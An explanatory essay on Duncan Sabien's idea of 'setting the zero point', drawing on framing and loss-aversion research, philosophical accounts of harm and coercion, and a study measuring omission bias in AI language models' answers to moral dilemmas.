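# "Setting the Zero Point": Duncan Sabien on how a baseline decides what counts as gain, loss or harm

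## What Sabien's essay says

Two people can agree about what happened, and roughly how large its effects were, but disagree about whether anything went wrong, often because they use different zero points. A zero point is the level on a scale that someone treats as the line between good and bad, or between acceptable and unacceptable. Setting the zero point means getting other people to accept such a line by taking it for granted instead of arguing for it. Duncan Sabien named this move in *Setting the Zero Point*, an essay he posted on 9 December 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion forum about clear reasoning.

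Sabien used to be the curriculum director of the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran four-and-a-half-day retreats to teach reasoning skills, as he mentions in a later essay, *Make More Grayspaces*. He has also written for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

Sabien credited two forerunners, *Setting the Default* by the blogger Scott Alexander and *Choosing the Zero Point* by a LessWrong writer who goes by orthonormal, and thought his own essay differed mainly in its examples. It has fourteen numbered entries, on subjects including strikes, pay for remote workers and AI art. He tried to teach readers to recognise a pattern, and told a commenter that raw examples work better than a pared-down explanation at least half the time. The essay reports no experiments, but psychologists' experiments on framing address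 whether the pattern affects people's judgements.

### A fall of seven points

Sabien's central image is of something sliding from right to left along a line. He thinks the line has no zero in the real world and the slide is just motion, but people draw a zero on it. Where they draw it changes how the same seven-point slide sounds. A fall from 87 to 80 sounds like a slight dip in something that is going well, while a fall from 7 to 0 sounds like the loss of everything there was. Only a fall from 2 to -5 crosses from good to bad, and Sabien thinks people who accept that version will behave noticeably differently from people who see only a slide.

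He applies the numbers to a dispute of his own. Sabien blocks more people on Facebook than most users do, and because his page sometimes hosts discussions that matter to his community, some members miss them without anyone noticing. By his account he and his critics agree about the trouble this causes. Call it five points. They disagree about whether those five points take the community from 87 to 82, from 12 to 7, or from 2 to -3. The first is a loss of about 6 percent and the second of about 42 percent. The third reverses the valence, meaning whether people judge the thing good or bad at all. (Even the percentages depend on a zero. A day at 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as a day at 10, because the Celsius zero is only a convention.)

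One reason to think the zero point shouldn't matter is that moving it doesn't change which option scores highest. In *Choosing the Zero Point* (2020), orthonormal imagines someone who scores every possible state of the world with a function U and always picks the option with the highest expected score. A second person uses V = U + 1, which moves the zero. The extra point applies to every option equally, so the two people always make the same choices.

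But people don't work that way, orthonormal says. Their sense of neutral sits roughly at the world they deal with every day, so when they learn of vast suffering nearby, they feel far below zero and respond with denial, guilt or despair. Orthonormal advises people to move their own zero to the world as it now appears, so that whatever they do about the suffering counts as a gain. This is the same move Sabien describes, but made openly and on oneself. If many bad things keep happening, though, a zero at "how things are right now" guarantees a slide into the negative, so orthonormal ends up preferring a zero at how the world would go if a random person like them were in their place.

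### Why Sabien calls it a dark art

Sabien reduces the pattern to two conditions. First, someone creates or assumes a zero point that divides the possibilities into a good side and a bad side. Second, the listener accepts that zero point through what Sabien calls "pressure or osmosis or hypnosis", without hearing an explicit argument for it. The accusation depends on the second condition, because anyone who calls a thing good or bad meets the first.

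Sabien uses "dark art", a term borrowed from the Harry Potter books, for an action that leaves someone else with an inaccurate picture of the world, in a way that helps the person acting or hurts the other. To test for one, he asks what the listeners would conclude if they had all the information and context, and time to think without pressure. If their conclusion would be very different, somebody has misled them. Sabien hoped to write a series on defending against the dark arts. He also offers a mock spell, "Tare detrimens!", because taring a scale means resetting it to zero.

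That definition doesn't require malice. People also set zero points out of their own fears and biases, often by reflex. Sabien doesn't separate these cases from the malicious ones, because they are hard to tell apart in a single encounter and because the listener's immediate task is the same in both, which is to notice a zero point they have absorbed without realizing it. Malice matters for longer-term questions, such as how to deal with the speaker in future, but he leaves those aside.

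However, leaving the zero point unstated is essential. An audience can reject an open argument for where the line belongs, but it has no claim to reject when a speaker talks as though everyone already knew where the line was and picks words that only make sense if it is there. If this works, listeners come to believe that the zero point is a feature of the world, when somebody put it there. Often both sides of a dispute do this at once with different zero points, and they compete over whose version comes to feel real to the people watching.

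This also explains how a zero point, which doesn't look like a factual claim, can give people an inaccurate picture of the world. In Sabien's view, they mistake an arbitrary line for a fact. A philosopher who thinks there are facts about right and wrong will reply that some lines are real, and that Sabien is too quick to call their placement arbitrary. That seems a fair objection to the number-line picture, but it does much less to weaken his complaint about setting the line without saying so, because a speaker who happens to be right about the line has still given the listener no way to tell.

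### Arguing about the line and assuming it

In two of the essay's first examples, a writer attacks a zero point openly, so neither involves a dark art. Sam Harris, an author and podcaster, has argued that no amount of wood smoke is healthy to breathe and that the cosy feeling people have about a fire in the hearth is badly mistaken. Sabien notes that readers tend to feel robbed rather than mildly disappointed, as though the correct number of fires per winter were higher than none. Culture set that zero point long before Harris, who is trying to get people to see it. Sabien grants that somebody could defend the occasional fire as a pleasure worth a little smoke, but he doesn't think most people who light one have reasoned that way.

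The philosopher Peter Singer does something similar in his drowning child argument. Nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to walk past a child drowning in front of them, but treats a donation that would save a distant child as optional. The dispute is over whether failing to help the distant child means passing up a chance to do good or falling short of a duty, not over what happens in either case. Singer argues that people draw the line between the two in the wrong place.

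Another example is the person who tells someone at a party, "You're ruining the vibe." Sabien asks whether the vibe was there first, whether the newcomer has to make sacrifices for it, and whether the others in the room have a right to it, so that spoiling it takes something from them. He thinks the answer is sometimes yes, but that people who use the phrase seldom seem to think there is a question to answer. People also treat their own habits as the neutral level when they judge how much wine to drink with dinner or how many years of school to make compulsory. When Sabien once said that playing video games for more than a few hours a day was bad, his opponent bet that he played for a couple of hours a day himself. Sabien's average in most years was zero, but he still thought it was the right bet to make.

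A commenter on the essay was unconvinced that Harris and Singer belong on the innocent side. In the commenter's view, both argued openly about a small question after settling a larger one without saying so. Harris is open about where he puts zero on the scale of physical health, but he has already chosen physical health as the scale. A fire might also do people good psychologically, or by giving a family a place to gather. Singer asks whether walking past the child would be wrong, which assumes that the case is about obligation. Someone might pull the child out of the water without thinking of duty, and for that person the argument may not extend from the pond to the distant child.

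Sabien replied that he liked the argument and agreed with it in general. He disputed only what the commenter had said about one of his own quarrels, over some essays he had deleted. His concession makes the contrast less clear-cut, because a writer can state a zero point openly without stating the scale, so openness comes in degrees. Still, Harris and Singer have stated a position that a reader can dispute, including its scale, as the commenter did, whereas the person guarding the vibe has not.

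### Framing, and splitting the scale

Another reader asked whether setting the zero point is a subset of framing, which means presenting something in a way that shapes how people judge it. Sabien said yes. Framing also includes choosing the scale, which is what the critic of Harris and Singer had in mind, and choosing which facts to mention and what to call them. A speaker who sets the zero point uses an existing scale and quietly chooses where on it good turns to bad.

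A commenter described a similar move and also gave it a spell name, "Scalo distinctus". When people care about the sum of two things, x + y, a speaker splits the sum into separate scales and judges every proposal by whichever scale looks worst. The commenter's example is one kind of environmentalism, where x is the state of the environment, y is the quality of human life, and both zeros are set at the time of the cavemen.

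In an example with invented numbers, the environment has fallen to -3 since the time of the cavemen and human life has risen to +20. A project would move them to -4 and +30. The sum would rise from 17 to 26, so the project looks excellent by that measure. But if projects are judged by the worst scale, this one looks like a disaster, because that scale falls from -3 to -4 and no gain in human life could make up for it. If the environment's zero is instead set at a ruined planet, the environment starts at +50 and the project takes it to +49. The worst scale is then human life, which rises from 20 to 30, so the same project passes.

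Once the scale is split, the zero point changes the decision as well as how people feel about it. It can't change the decision on a single scale, for the reason orthonormal gave. The commenter made the same observation and suspected that splitting is one of the main reasons people set zero points at all. A skilled speaker keeps splitting, dividing "the environment" into carbon dioxide, pollution, lost biodiversity, rising seas, dwindling resources and extinct species, so that six scales get worse while one gets better. Running out of copper ore is mostly a problem for human beings, but the speaker can still count it as harm to the environment. Eventually the only proposals that survive are those that make nothing worse on any scale.

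This is a caricature of environmentalists. People may also have honest reasons to keep scales apart, such as believing that no amount of comfort makes up for an extinction. But that is a claim about which trades are acceptable, and a speaker can make it openly.

### What to do about it

Sabien proposes two remedies. The first is to notice when someone is setting a zero point, and then decide deliberately whether to accept it. He believes most dark arts lose most of their power once the target recognises them. He has no data for this, though one reader who later reviewed *Setting the Zero Point* reported sometimes catching the habit in themselves, for example about how clean an apartment is supposed to be. The second remedy is to name the zero point in the conversation, so that the two sides can agree on one or at least know that this is what they disagree about. Sabien admits that this almost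 never happens in political disputes, because each side has too much to gain from pressing its own view as forcefully as it can.

Knowing the concept doesn't guarantee that someone will avoid setting the zero point. In the discussion under the essay, Sabien described some criticism of himself as "libel" while going over an old grievance. He later apologised for setting the zero point again.

Sabien also warns readers against misusing the label. He compares it to "sealioning", which means pestering someone with endless polite questions in bad faith. That word helps people recognise a recurring pattern and reuse responses that worked before. It does harm once they start fighting over which questions are really sealioning, attacking whatever gets the label and defending whatever doesn't. Sabien would rather ask what people gain by noticing that a case partly fits the pattern, and he said in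 advance that he would not argue over whether a given example counts. This is sensible advice for a conversation, but it makes the concept harder to test, because no single case can show that he has defined it wrongly. The label is also easy to use against people. One commenter remarked that sorting moves into shady and fair ones itself feels like setting a zero point.

Another commenter takes a gentler approach and names the value behind the complaint. Someone who objects to a ruined vibe presumably cares about something, perhaps a quiet evening with old friends. The commenter says what that seems to be, tries to understand what it is like to care about it, and only then brings up other things that might also matter. The order is important because people who don't feel heard tend to stop talking. The method works on any complaint, whether or not a zero point lies behind it. It also requires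 no knowledge of the subject in dispute, which is a large part of its appeal to the commenter, who claims a poor memory for facts.

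## Why moving the zero changes judgements

In the standard theory of rational choice, moving the zero doesn't change how options rank, as orthonormal's example of U and V illustrated. An option's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' scores, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. If every score rises by c, an option that was worth p₁U₁ + p₂U₂ is now worth p₁(U₁ + c) + p₂(U₂ + c). Since the probabilities add up to 1, every option's expected utility rises by c, so the order of the options stays the same. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number doesn't change the order either.

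If people choose differently when only the zero has moved, they aren't maximising expected utility. Psychologists have plenty of evidence that people do choose differently, though they disagree about the causes.

### Moving one's own zero

In *Choosing the Zero Point*, orthonormal describes reading essays that told readers what monsters they had been for eating meat. An essay by Rob Bensinger gave the same arguments but advised activists to present their cause as "an astonishingly promising, efficient, and uncrowded opportunity to do good". Orthonormal writes that it shouldn't have had a different effect from the others, but it convinced orthonormal to eat much less meat.

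Because of that experience, orthonormal advises people to reset their own zero as a cure for denial, guilt and despair. Once they have tried it on themselves, orthonormal recommends using the reset to persuade others too, which is nearly the opposite of Sabien's advice to be on guard against zeros that others set.

Resetting the zero point can change people's choices, as when someone stops denying a problem and starts working on it. Orthonormal rightly reassures readers that the reset wouldn't change any choice a perfect utilitarian makes, but the advice is for human beings, and it is supposed to work on them because they aren't perfect utilitarians. The reset is also done openly only when people do it to themselves. A campaigner who quietly presents a duty as a thrilling opportunity has set the zero point for the audience, even if the intention is kind.

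The advice needs care in a world that is getting worse. Suppose things decline by 10 points a year, and one person's work reduces the decline to 6. That person scores -6 if the zero is set at the start of the year, and will score lower still next year. Orthonormal's preferred zero is what would have happened with a random comparable person in their place. If that replacement would have made no difference, the same work scores +4.

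### One gamble and three zeros

Loss aversion, which means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain, is enough to make the zero matter. Suppose someone is choosing between two options on a scale of wellbeing, and counts gains at face value but multiplies losses by 2.25. Option A gives 80 for certain. Option B gives an even chance of 87 or 74, an average of 80.5.

| Zero point | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
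|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80.5 | B |
| 80 | 0 | -3.25 | A |
| 90 | -22.5 | -21.375 | B |

With the zero at 80, B offers a gain of 7 or a loss of 6. The loss counts as 13.5, so the average is (7 - 13.5) / 2 = -3.25, and standing still looks better. With the zero at 90, all three outcomes are losses, so the multiplier applies to all of them. This is the harmless kind of change described at the start of this section, and B looks better again.

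So with loss aversion alone, the zero changes the choice only if it falls within the range of outcomes. In this example, the chooser prefers A when the zero is between 74.8 and 85.2, and B otherwise. Similarly, on Sabien's number line, the slide that alarms people is the one that crosses zero.

The multiplier of 2.25 comes from a small study by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1992), *Advances in Prospect Theory*. They recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford for three one-hour sessions and paid them a flat fee, so the gambles were hypothetical. The median student would accept a 50% chance of losing $100 only if the other 50% paid at least $202. When they fitted their full model to each student's choices, the median multiplier was 2.25. The model is part of prospect theory, their account of how people actually choose, in which people count gains and losses from a reference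 point instead of scoring final outcomes.

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) collected 607 estimates from 150 articles. On the scale it used, a value of 1 means that losses and gains weigh the same. The mean estimate was 1.955, with a 95 percent interval from 1.820 to 2.102. A 2021 working-paper version gave a median of 1.69 and reported that about 94 percent of the estimates were above 1.

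Others think the typical figure is much lower. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart fitted one model to the raw data of 17 articles and got an average of 1.31. Yechiam and Zeif re-analysed the data of Brown and colleagues and, according to *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), found only 1.07 for gambles whose gains and losses were equally large and came in no particular order, which was not significantly different from 1. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, summarises five further studies by Zeif and Yechiam with 2,001 participants. They found no loss aversion for small amounts when gains and losses appeared symmetrically and in random order, but they did reproduce an earlier team's loss aversion when they used that team's method.

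The dispute matters even for the toy example. With the zero at 80, A beats B only if the multiplier is above 7/6, or about 1.17. At 1.955 A wins comfortably, and at 1.31 it wins narrowly. At 1.07 B wins, and moving the zero no longer changes which option is better. As a rough guide, I think loss aversion is probably real for substantial stakes and doubtful for trivial ones.

### Six hundred lives

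The best-known experiment on framing, which doesn't depend on loss aversion, comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia imagined a disease that would kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. A second group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. The first programme would result in 400 deaths, and the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would.

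In the first group 72 percent took the certain option. In the second, only 22 percent did.

Describing the outcomes as lives saved puts the zero at 600 deaths, so every outcome is a gain or no change. Describing them as deaths puts the zero at no deaths, so every outcome is a loss or no change. Tversky and Kahneman explain the effect on people's choices by diminishing sensitivity, which means that each further step away from the zero matters less than the one before. For example, the difference between winning $10 and $20 feels bigger than that between $110 and $120. A multiplier on losses couldn't reverse anyone's choice, because it would apply to both programmes equally.

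The curve they later fitted to the graduate students' choices about money illustrates this. It raises each amount to the power 0.88. Saving 200 people is then worth about 106, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 about 93, so certainty wins. Losing 400 people counts as about -195, and a two-in-three chance of losing 600 as about -186, so the gamble wins. (Prospect theory also holds that people give too little weight to moderate and high probabilities, which pushes in the same direction here.)

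The same mechanism can trap someone who doesn't update their zero. Tversky and Kahneman describe a bettor who has lost $140 at the racetrack and is considering a $10 bet at 15 to 1 on the last race. Counting from the present, the bettor could win $140 or lose $10. Counting from the start of the day, the bettor could break even or end $150 down instead of $140. Their theory predicts more gambling in the second case, and they point out that long shots are most popular in the last race of the day. This gives some support to orthonormal's advice to count from where things are now.

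*A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* describes the disease result as a reliable finding, reported in hundreds of papers. In a British sample of about 3,500 people, *The role of personality, authoritarianism and cognition* found that the negative description roughly quadrupled the odds of choosing the gamble. The effect was strong among both Leave and Remain voters in the 2016 referendum on EU membership.

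One old worry is that the two descriptions aren't equivalent. The sentence about saving 200 people leaves out what happens to the other 400, while the risky option states both possible outcomes, so a reader might suspect that some of the 400 will live. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) found that the effect remains when the descriptions leave nothing out. The study also builds on earlier findings that challenge the usual explanations of the effect, so the effect is better established than the theory behind it.

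In the classic calculator problem, people were more willing to drive across town to save $5 on a $15 calculator than on a $125 one, as though the percentage saved mattered more than the amount. This resembles Sabien's point that the same five-point loss sounds worse from 12 than from 87. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, a preregistered replication, found almost no difference in willingness between the two prices. The effect size fell from 0.38 to 0.07, where 0 means no association. Most people in both groups seem to have refused the trip, which left little room for a difference to show. I therefore wouldn't dismiss the idea, but it has less support than the disease problem.

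### Wage cuts and price rises

A survey by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, reported in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), is better evidence of whether people think somebody has behaved badly than questions about lives saved or gambles for money. In 1984 and 1985, they telephoned randomly selected residents of Toronto and Vancouver, described something a firm had done, and asked whether it was fair. When they compared two versions of a question, they asked each person only one.

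Three of their pairs describe much the same cost to workers or customers, once as a loss and once as a smaller gain.

| Described as a loss | Judged unfair | Described as a smaller gain | Judged unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages cut by 7%, with no inflation | 62% of 125 | Wages raised by 5%, with 12% inflation | 22% of 129 |
| Wages cut by 10% | 61% of 100 | A customary 10% bonus dropped | 20% of 98 |
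| A scarce car priced $200 above list | 71% of 130 | A $200 discount on the car dropped | 42% of 123 |

In the first pair, workers lose about 7 percent of their buying power either way. A majority of respondents condemned the employer in one version, and more than three quarters excused it in the other.

People also judged the same wage differently depending on who received it. In one scenario, a photocopying shop pays its one employee $9 an hour, but unemployment rises and similar shops start hiring at $7. When the owner cut the employee's pay to $7, 83 percent called it unfair. When the employee left and the owner paid $7 to a replacement, who had no earlier wage to lose, 73 percent found that acceptable.

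Kahneman and colleagues call the old wage or price a reference transaction. It serves as the standard because it is normal, even if it isn't just. Terms that people first resent can become the standard once everyone is used to them. Sabien similarly describes people absorbing a line without hearing an argument for it, but here the cause is habit, and nobody has to be persuading anyone. Kahneman and colleagues also expect the most disagreement where more than one reference is available. If competitors raise wages and a firm doesn't, its workers have lost nothing compared with last month but have fallen behind their peers.

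However, a reference point for gains and losses differs from a moral line between good and bad, because people can recognize a loss without thinking anyone did wrong. In one survey question, a shortage raised the wholesale price of lettuce by 30 cents a head and a grocer passed the whole increase on. Customers lost 30 cents a head compared with the usual price, but 79 percent of respondents found the increase acceptable. Three quarters accepted a rent rise that covered a landlord's higher costs, even though the tenant was on a fixed income and would have to move. Most respondents thought a firm was entitled to protect its usual profit, even at the expense of customers or tenants.

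The disease problem has the same limit. Nobody in either group has to think that deaths are acceptable, and the wording changes which risk people take, not where they draw the line between good and bad. These studies support part of Sabien's claim, that judgements shift with the zero. They don't test whether a speaker can make listeners adopt a moral line by talking as though it were obvious.

### Swapping what happens if nobody acts

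A default can work like a zero point when people treat leaving things alone as neutral and count only interventions as choices. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested AI language models for this with 218 pairs of moral dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies on the road in pain, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the question is whether to tell the friend to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop the friend.

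A model should answer yes and then no if it prioritizes ending the deer's suffering, or no and then yes if it prioritizes keeping the deer alive. If it answers no both times, the deer suffers in one version and dies in the other, and the answers have only inaction in common. Lee and colleagues count two noes as omission bias and two yeses as action bias.

Across eight models, omission bias appeared in 30 percent of the pairs on average. It ranged from 6.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 percent for Gemma 3 12B, a small model with downloadable weights. Action bias averaged about 6 percent but reached nearly 23 percent in Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model with the least omission bias. In each of three model families, the larger version showed less omission bias. In the Llama family, it fell from 49 to 11 percent. Five additional models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, averaged about 17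 percent. All of these models are well behind the best available by late 2026, so the figures may not apply to newer models.

The averages also overstate how often the bias would appear in ordinary dilemmas. The researchers began with 657 usable pairs and had a language model answer them as five kinds of moral philosopher. They kept a pair only if at least two of these philosophers consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The eight models averaged about 17 percent on a random sample of all the pairs, compared with 30 percent on the pairs that were kept.

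Answering no both times isn't necessarily a mistake, either. Someone who believes that doing harm is worse than allowing it, or that other people's decisions deserve some deference, could defend both answers in some of these dilemmas. The test can detect that someone is sensitive to the default, but not whether that sensitivity is justified.

The result also shouldn't be read as loss aversion. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that several models weighed gains and losses about equally when choosing between gambles, with some multipliers above 1 and others below, even though their ratings of gains and losses were lopsided. If the models in OMIT are similar, something other than an extra weight on losses makes them favour inaction.

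Lee and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by changing the instructions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut average omission bias from 30 to 14 percent, but action bias rose from about 6 to 14 percent, so part of the improvement came from models making the opposite error. Asking a model to state a general moral principle before answering reduced omission bias to about 21 percent. They also had the models give a tentative answer, imagine the same dilemma with the default reversed, and then answer again. This resembles Sabien's advice that people notice the zero and ask whether they accept it, but in these models it raised omission bias to 57 percent. The researchers suspect that the tentative answer caused the increase, because a model that has already chosen inaction may use the remaining steps to justify it.

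## How a baseline assigns harm and blame

Anyone who says that a person made things worse is comparing what happened with some alternative, called the baseline. In disputes about harm, people mostly use one of three baselines: how things were before, how they would otherwise have gone, or what others owed the person who complains. Often all three lead to the same conclusion. When a thief takes a wallet, for example, the owner had it yesterday, would have had it today and has a right to it. Problems arise when the baselines lead to different conclusions and nobody has said which one they are using.

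### A move to Oklahoma

In one of Sabien's examples, an engineer joins a tech company in 2018 and moves to San Francisco. The company pays the engineer more than other recruits of similar skill, probably because the city is expensive, but no company policy or contract clause covers this. In 2020, everyone starts working from home because of the pandemic. A year later, the engineer moves to a quiet property in Oklahoma and continues to do the same excellent work. The question is whether the company should cut the engineer's pay.

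Sabien gives no figures, so suppose the salary is $180,000 and housing in San Francisco costs $60,000 a year, which leaves $120,000. Housing in Oklahoma costs $20,000 a year. The company wants to cut the salary to $150,000, which would leave $130,000 after housing in Oklahoma.

| Baseline | What the engineer has at the baseline | Position after the move and the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Before, counting salary | $180,000 | $30,000 worse |
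| Before, counting money left after housing | $120,000 | $10,000 better |
| Otherwise, if the company had left the pay alone | $160,000 after housing | $30,000 worse |
| Otherwise, if the engineer had stayed put | $120,000 after housing | $10,000 better |
| Owed, if the extra pay was for the work | $180,000 salary | $30,000 worse |
| Owed, if the extra pay was for the rent | $150,000 salary | No difference |

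Even people who agree on a baseline can reach opposite verdicts. If they compare the present with the past, they still have to choose what to count. If they compare it with what would otherwise have happened, they have to choose which decision to imagine was never made, and the engineer and the company will each naturally pick the other's.

Sabien asks whether the company owes the engineer the extra $30,000 a year. If that money was payment for the work, the company is taking it away even though the work hasn't changed, and how the engineer spends it is none of the company's business. If it was help with the rent, the engineer is asking to keep money meant for a cost that no longer exists.

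He doesn't answer, but his wording suggests the money is already the engineer's to reassign. He describes the engineer as moving some compensation from housing to savings, or to a nicer television. A company that had paid the same $30,000 as a separate housing allowance would probably find it easier to stop paying it, since people in the 1986 fairness survey accepted a dropped bonus far more readily than a wage cut.

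Strikes work similarly, except that each side blames the other. When railway workers or teachers walk out, Sabien says, everyone agrees that the strike does a lot of damage. People who take running trains and open schools for granted think the strikers broke a working system. The strikers' supporters point to workers who have struggled for years to get a couple of paid sick days. They think the system was already broken and the strike forces somebody to repair it.

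Asking what would otherwise have happened doesn't settle who is to blame. The trains would have run without the walkout, but they would also have run if the employer had agreed to the sick days. Both decisions made a difference, so blaming only one side requires some view about what each owed the other.

### Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

Many philosophers nonetheless favor a counterfactual account, on which an event harms someone if that person would have been better off without it, and the size of the harm is the difference. This account works even when someone's condition would have worsened anyway. Suppose a patient's health falls from 60 to 50 during treatment, but would have fallen to 20 without it. The patient is 10 points worse off than before treatment but 30 points better off than they would have been without it, so it would be odd to say that the treatment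 did harm.

A standard objection is that the account turns failures to benefit someone into harms. Suppose a man buys a concert ticket as a surprise for a friend, then decides to keep it. The friend would have been better off if the man had given it away as planned, so on this account he harmed the friend by keeping it. Most people would say the friend only missed out on something nice. By the same reasoning, a company that plans a pay rise and then decides against it harms its staff, and anyone who keeps money they were about to donate harms the distant child it would have helped.

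A defender can accept these results and say that many harms are small, or that harming someone is often permissible. That is consistent, but then we can't tell whether someone has a valid complaint just from knowing that they were harmed. The other obvious fix is to count a loss as a harm only if the person had a claim to what they lost. This gives the right answer in the ticket case, but it makes harm depend on what people owe each other, which is often what they are arguing about.

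The account can also understate harm. If a gunman shoots someone whom a rival would have shot a moment later, the victim is hardly worse off than if the gunman had not fired, but people don't conclude that the gunman did almost no harm.

### Nozick's slave owner

The philosopher Robert Nozick faced the same choice of baselines when he tried to define coercion in a 1969 article. A robber who demands money or a life is making a threat, while an employer who promises wages for work is making an offer. Kiener explains in the encyclopedia entry *Coercion* that the difference depends on a baseline. A threat proposes to make someone worse off than the baseline if they refuse, and an offer proposes to make them better off than the baseline if they agree.

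Nozick used two baselines, what people would normally expect to happen and what morality requires. In the robber's case, the two agree, because people normally expect not to be shot and are also entitled not to be. Nozick also imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day the owner proposes to skip the next day's beating if and only if the slave does a certain thing.

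The owner's proposal to beat the slave unless he obeys is an offer or a threat depending on the baseline. It is an offer compared with the usual morning, because the slave can escape a beating that was otherwise certain. It is a threat compared with what morality requires, because nobody should be beating or owning him.

Nozick's solution was to use whichever course of events the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the one without beatings, so the proposal is a threat. That is surely right, but the rule is less convincing when the recipient usually gets more than they are owed. Suppose the company tells the engineer before the move that anyone who leaves San Francisco will earn $150,000, and suppose that is all it owes someone in Oklahoma. The engineer prefers the usual $180,000, so by Nozick's rule the company has made a threat, even though it proposes to pay everything it owes. Kiener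 notes that Daniel Lyons, among others, criticised Nozick for letting the recipient's preference decide.

Harry Frankfurt objected to using the usual course of events as a baseline at all. In the example given in *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer. An employer could likewise say that a pay cut is only a poorer offer.

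Another problem is that the person making the proposal may have created the baseline. The slave owner's proposal looks generous only because he has been beating the slave every day. Another philosopher, David Zimmerman, gave a milder case in which someone offers a person a badly paid job while preventing them from looking for work elsewhere. The job is better than nothing, but the employer is the reason the person has no other option. Zimmerman concluded that such an offer can coerce.

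Some philosophers use only the moral baseline and hold that a proposal coerces only if it is illegitimate. Their critics reply that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is coercing someone legitimately. They also call the definition circular, because if a proposal has to be wrong to count as coercion, calling it coercion can't help show that it is wrong. Joel Feinberg avoided baselines and looked instead at how bad a person's alternatives are and how much pressure they feel. But as Kiener reports, philosophers who define coercion without appealing to morality often admit that they need a value judgement later, to say when coercion makes consent invalid or excuses a wrong.

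### Words that come with a baseline

In everyday talk, people usually pick up a baseline from the words they use instead of choosing one as deliberately as Nozick did. A comment under Sabien's essay gives some examples. "Earning a living" suggests that people don't deserve to be kept alive unless someone pays them. "Opportunity cost", the value of the best alternative a person gave up, sets the zero at perfect behaviour, so everything people actually do counts as a loss.

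In *The power of moral words*, Capraro and Vanzo (2019) tested whether such words change what people do. They had Americans recruited online play an extreme version of the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide some money and the other has no say. In this version, the decider could only keep all of a 50-cent bonus or let the other person have all of it. The instructions differed only in the verb. Some people chose between "steal from the other participant" and "don't steal", others between "give" and "don't give", and the remaining groups read "take", "demand", "donate" or "boost". The payments were real and were the same in every group.

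After removing duplicate entries and people who misunderstood the rules, Capraro and Vanzo had 567 participants, about 95 per word. Overall, 14.1 percent let the other person have the money. The share was 5.0 percent when the word was "boost" and 29.5 percent, nearly six times as high, when it was "steal".

The dictator game is a good choice for this because the other person does nothing, so the results can't be explained by what players expect each other to do. Earlier researchers had found that people cooperate more in a game when it is called the Community Game than when it is called the Wall Street Game. But the name might only have changed what players expected of each other, since each player's best move in that game may depend on what the other will do.

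In a second study, 221 new people read all the versions and rated each action from extremely wrong to extremely right. People in the first study had been more generous in versions with a wider gap between the ratings of the generous action and the selfish one. With each rating scaled from -1 to 1, a gap half a point wider went with roughly three times the odds of letting the other person have the money.

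This experiment is closer to what Sabien describes than the disease problem or the wage survey. To "steal" money is to take it from its owner, so the word implies that the 50 cents already belong to the other person, though nobody argues for that. The result also fits his claim that the assumption influences behaviour. But it depends heavily on the very strong word "steal", which differed reliably from every other word, while "take" and "give" didn't differ reliably from each other. Earlier comparisons of giving and taking had also produced mixed results, so subtly changing who seems to own the money may have little effect without an accusation. Even when the instructions called it stealing, about 70 percent of people kept the money.

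### Culture as the tiebreaker

Scott Alexander's *Setting the Default*, which Sabien credited as one of his forerunners, is about baselines that a whole society sets. Anders Sandberg describes its central case in *Defaults, status quo, and disagreements about sex*. Adam is bored with his sex life and goes to kinky clubs. His partner Steve is strongly monogamous and furious about it. Both want to stay together, at least for the children, so one of them will have to give way. A therapist therefore seems to have to decide whose demand is unreasonable.

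Alexander thinks Adam's and Steve's personalities and circumstances will help settle the disagreement, but that the surrounding culture always casts "the tiebreaker vote". In a culture that expects monogamy, Adam is asking for a special exemption. In a culture of swingers, Steve is trying to control his partner, though neither man's wishes have changed. The culture doesn't force anything on couples who agree, since two people who both want monogamy can have it among swingers. But when a couple disagrees, the culture determines which partner has to justify himself.

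Sandberg points out that a demand can be moral without being reasonable. Insisting that a partner obey copyright law to the letter might be moral, but most people would find it eccentric. He also shows that a default can work through institutions as well as opinions. He discusses a man who wanted chemical castration to control a sex addiction and save his 45-year marriage. Sandberg expects medicine to help such a man, who wants to move towards the norm, more readily than a monogamous partner who wants a drug to become more tolerant of affairs.

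He regards most of this as bias. People who are nearer the norm or aren't asking for a change have an advantage, but that advantage doesn't show what is right. He grants that change has practical drawbacks, and he considers the objection that social norms often embody accepted morality. He answers that morality has often improved because a few people loudly disagreed with the norm.

Sabien makes the same point with a less private example, clothing. In 2022 people in democratic countries cheered Iranian women who took off the hijab and refused to let a government dictate what they covered. Sabien says nudists laughed at this, because most of those countries still require everyone to wear trousers, or something like them, in public.

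### Thirty deleted essays

Sabien also applied his concept to a dispute he had with LessWrong's administrators. Early in the site's relaunch, he wrote an essay every day for a month under a pseudonym. He later withdrew all thirty and asked the administrators to help close the account. As he saw it, everyone agreed about the size of the damage, such as the broken links, but disagreed about where to set the zero point. He set his at a world in which LessWrong didn't exist, so removing the essays made a large positive number somewhat smaller. He thought the administrators set theirs at the site's state the week before, so any decline counted as negative, but he invited them to correct him.

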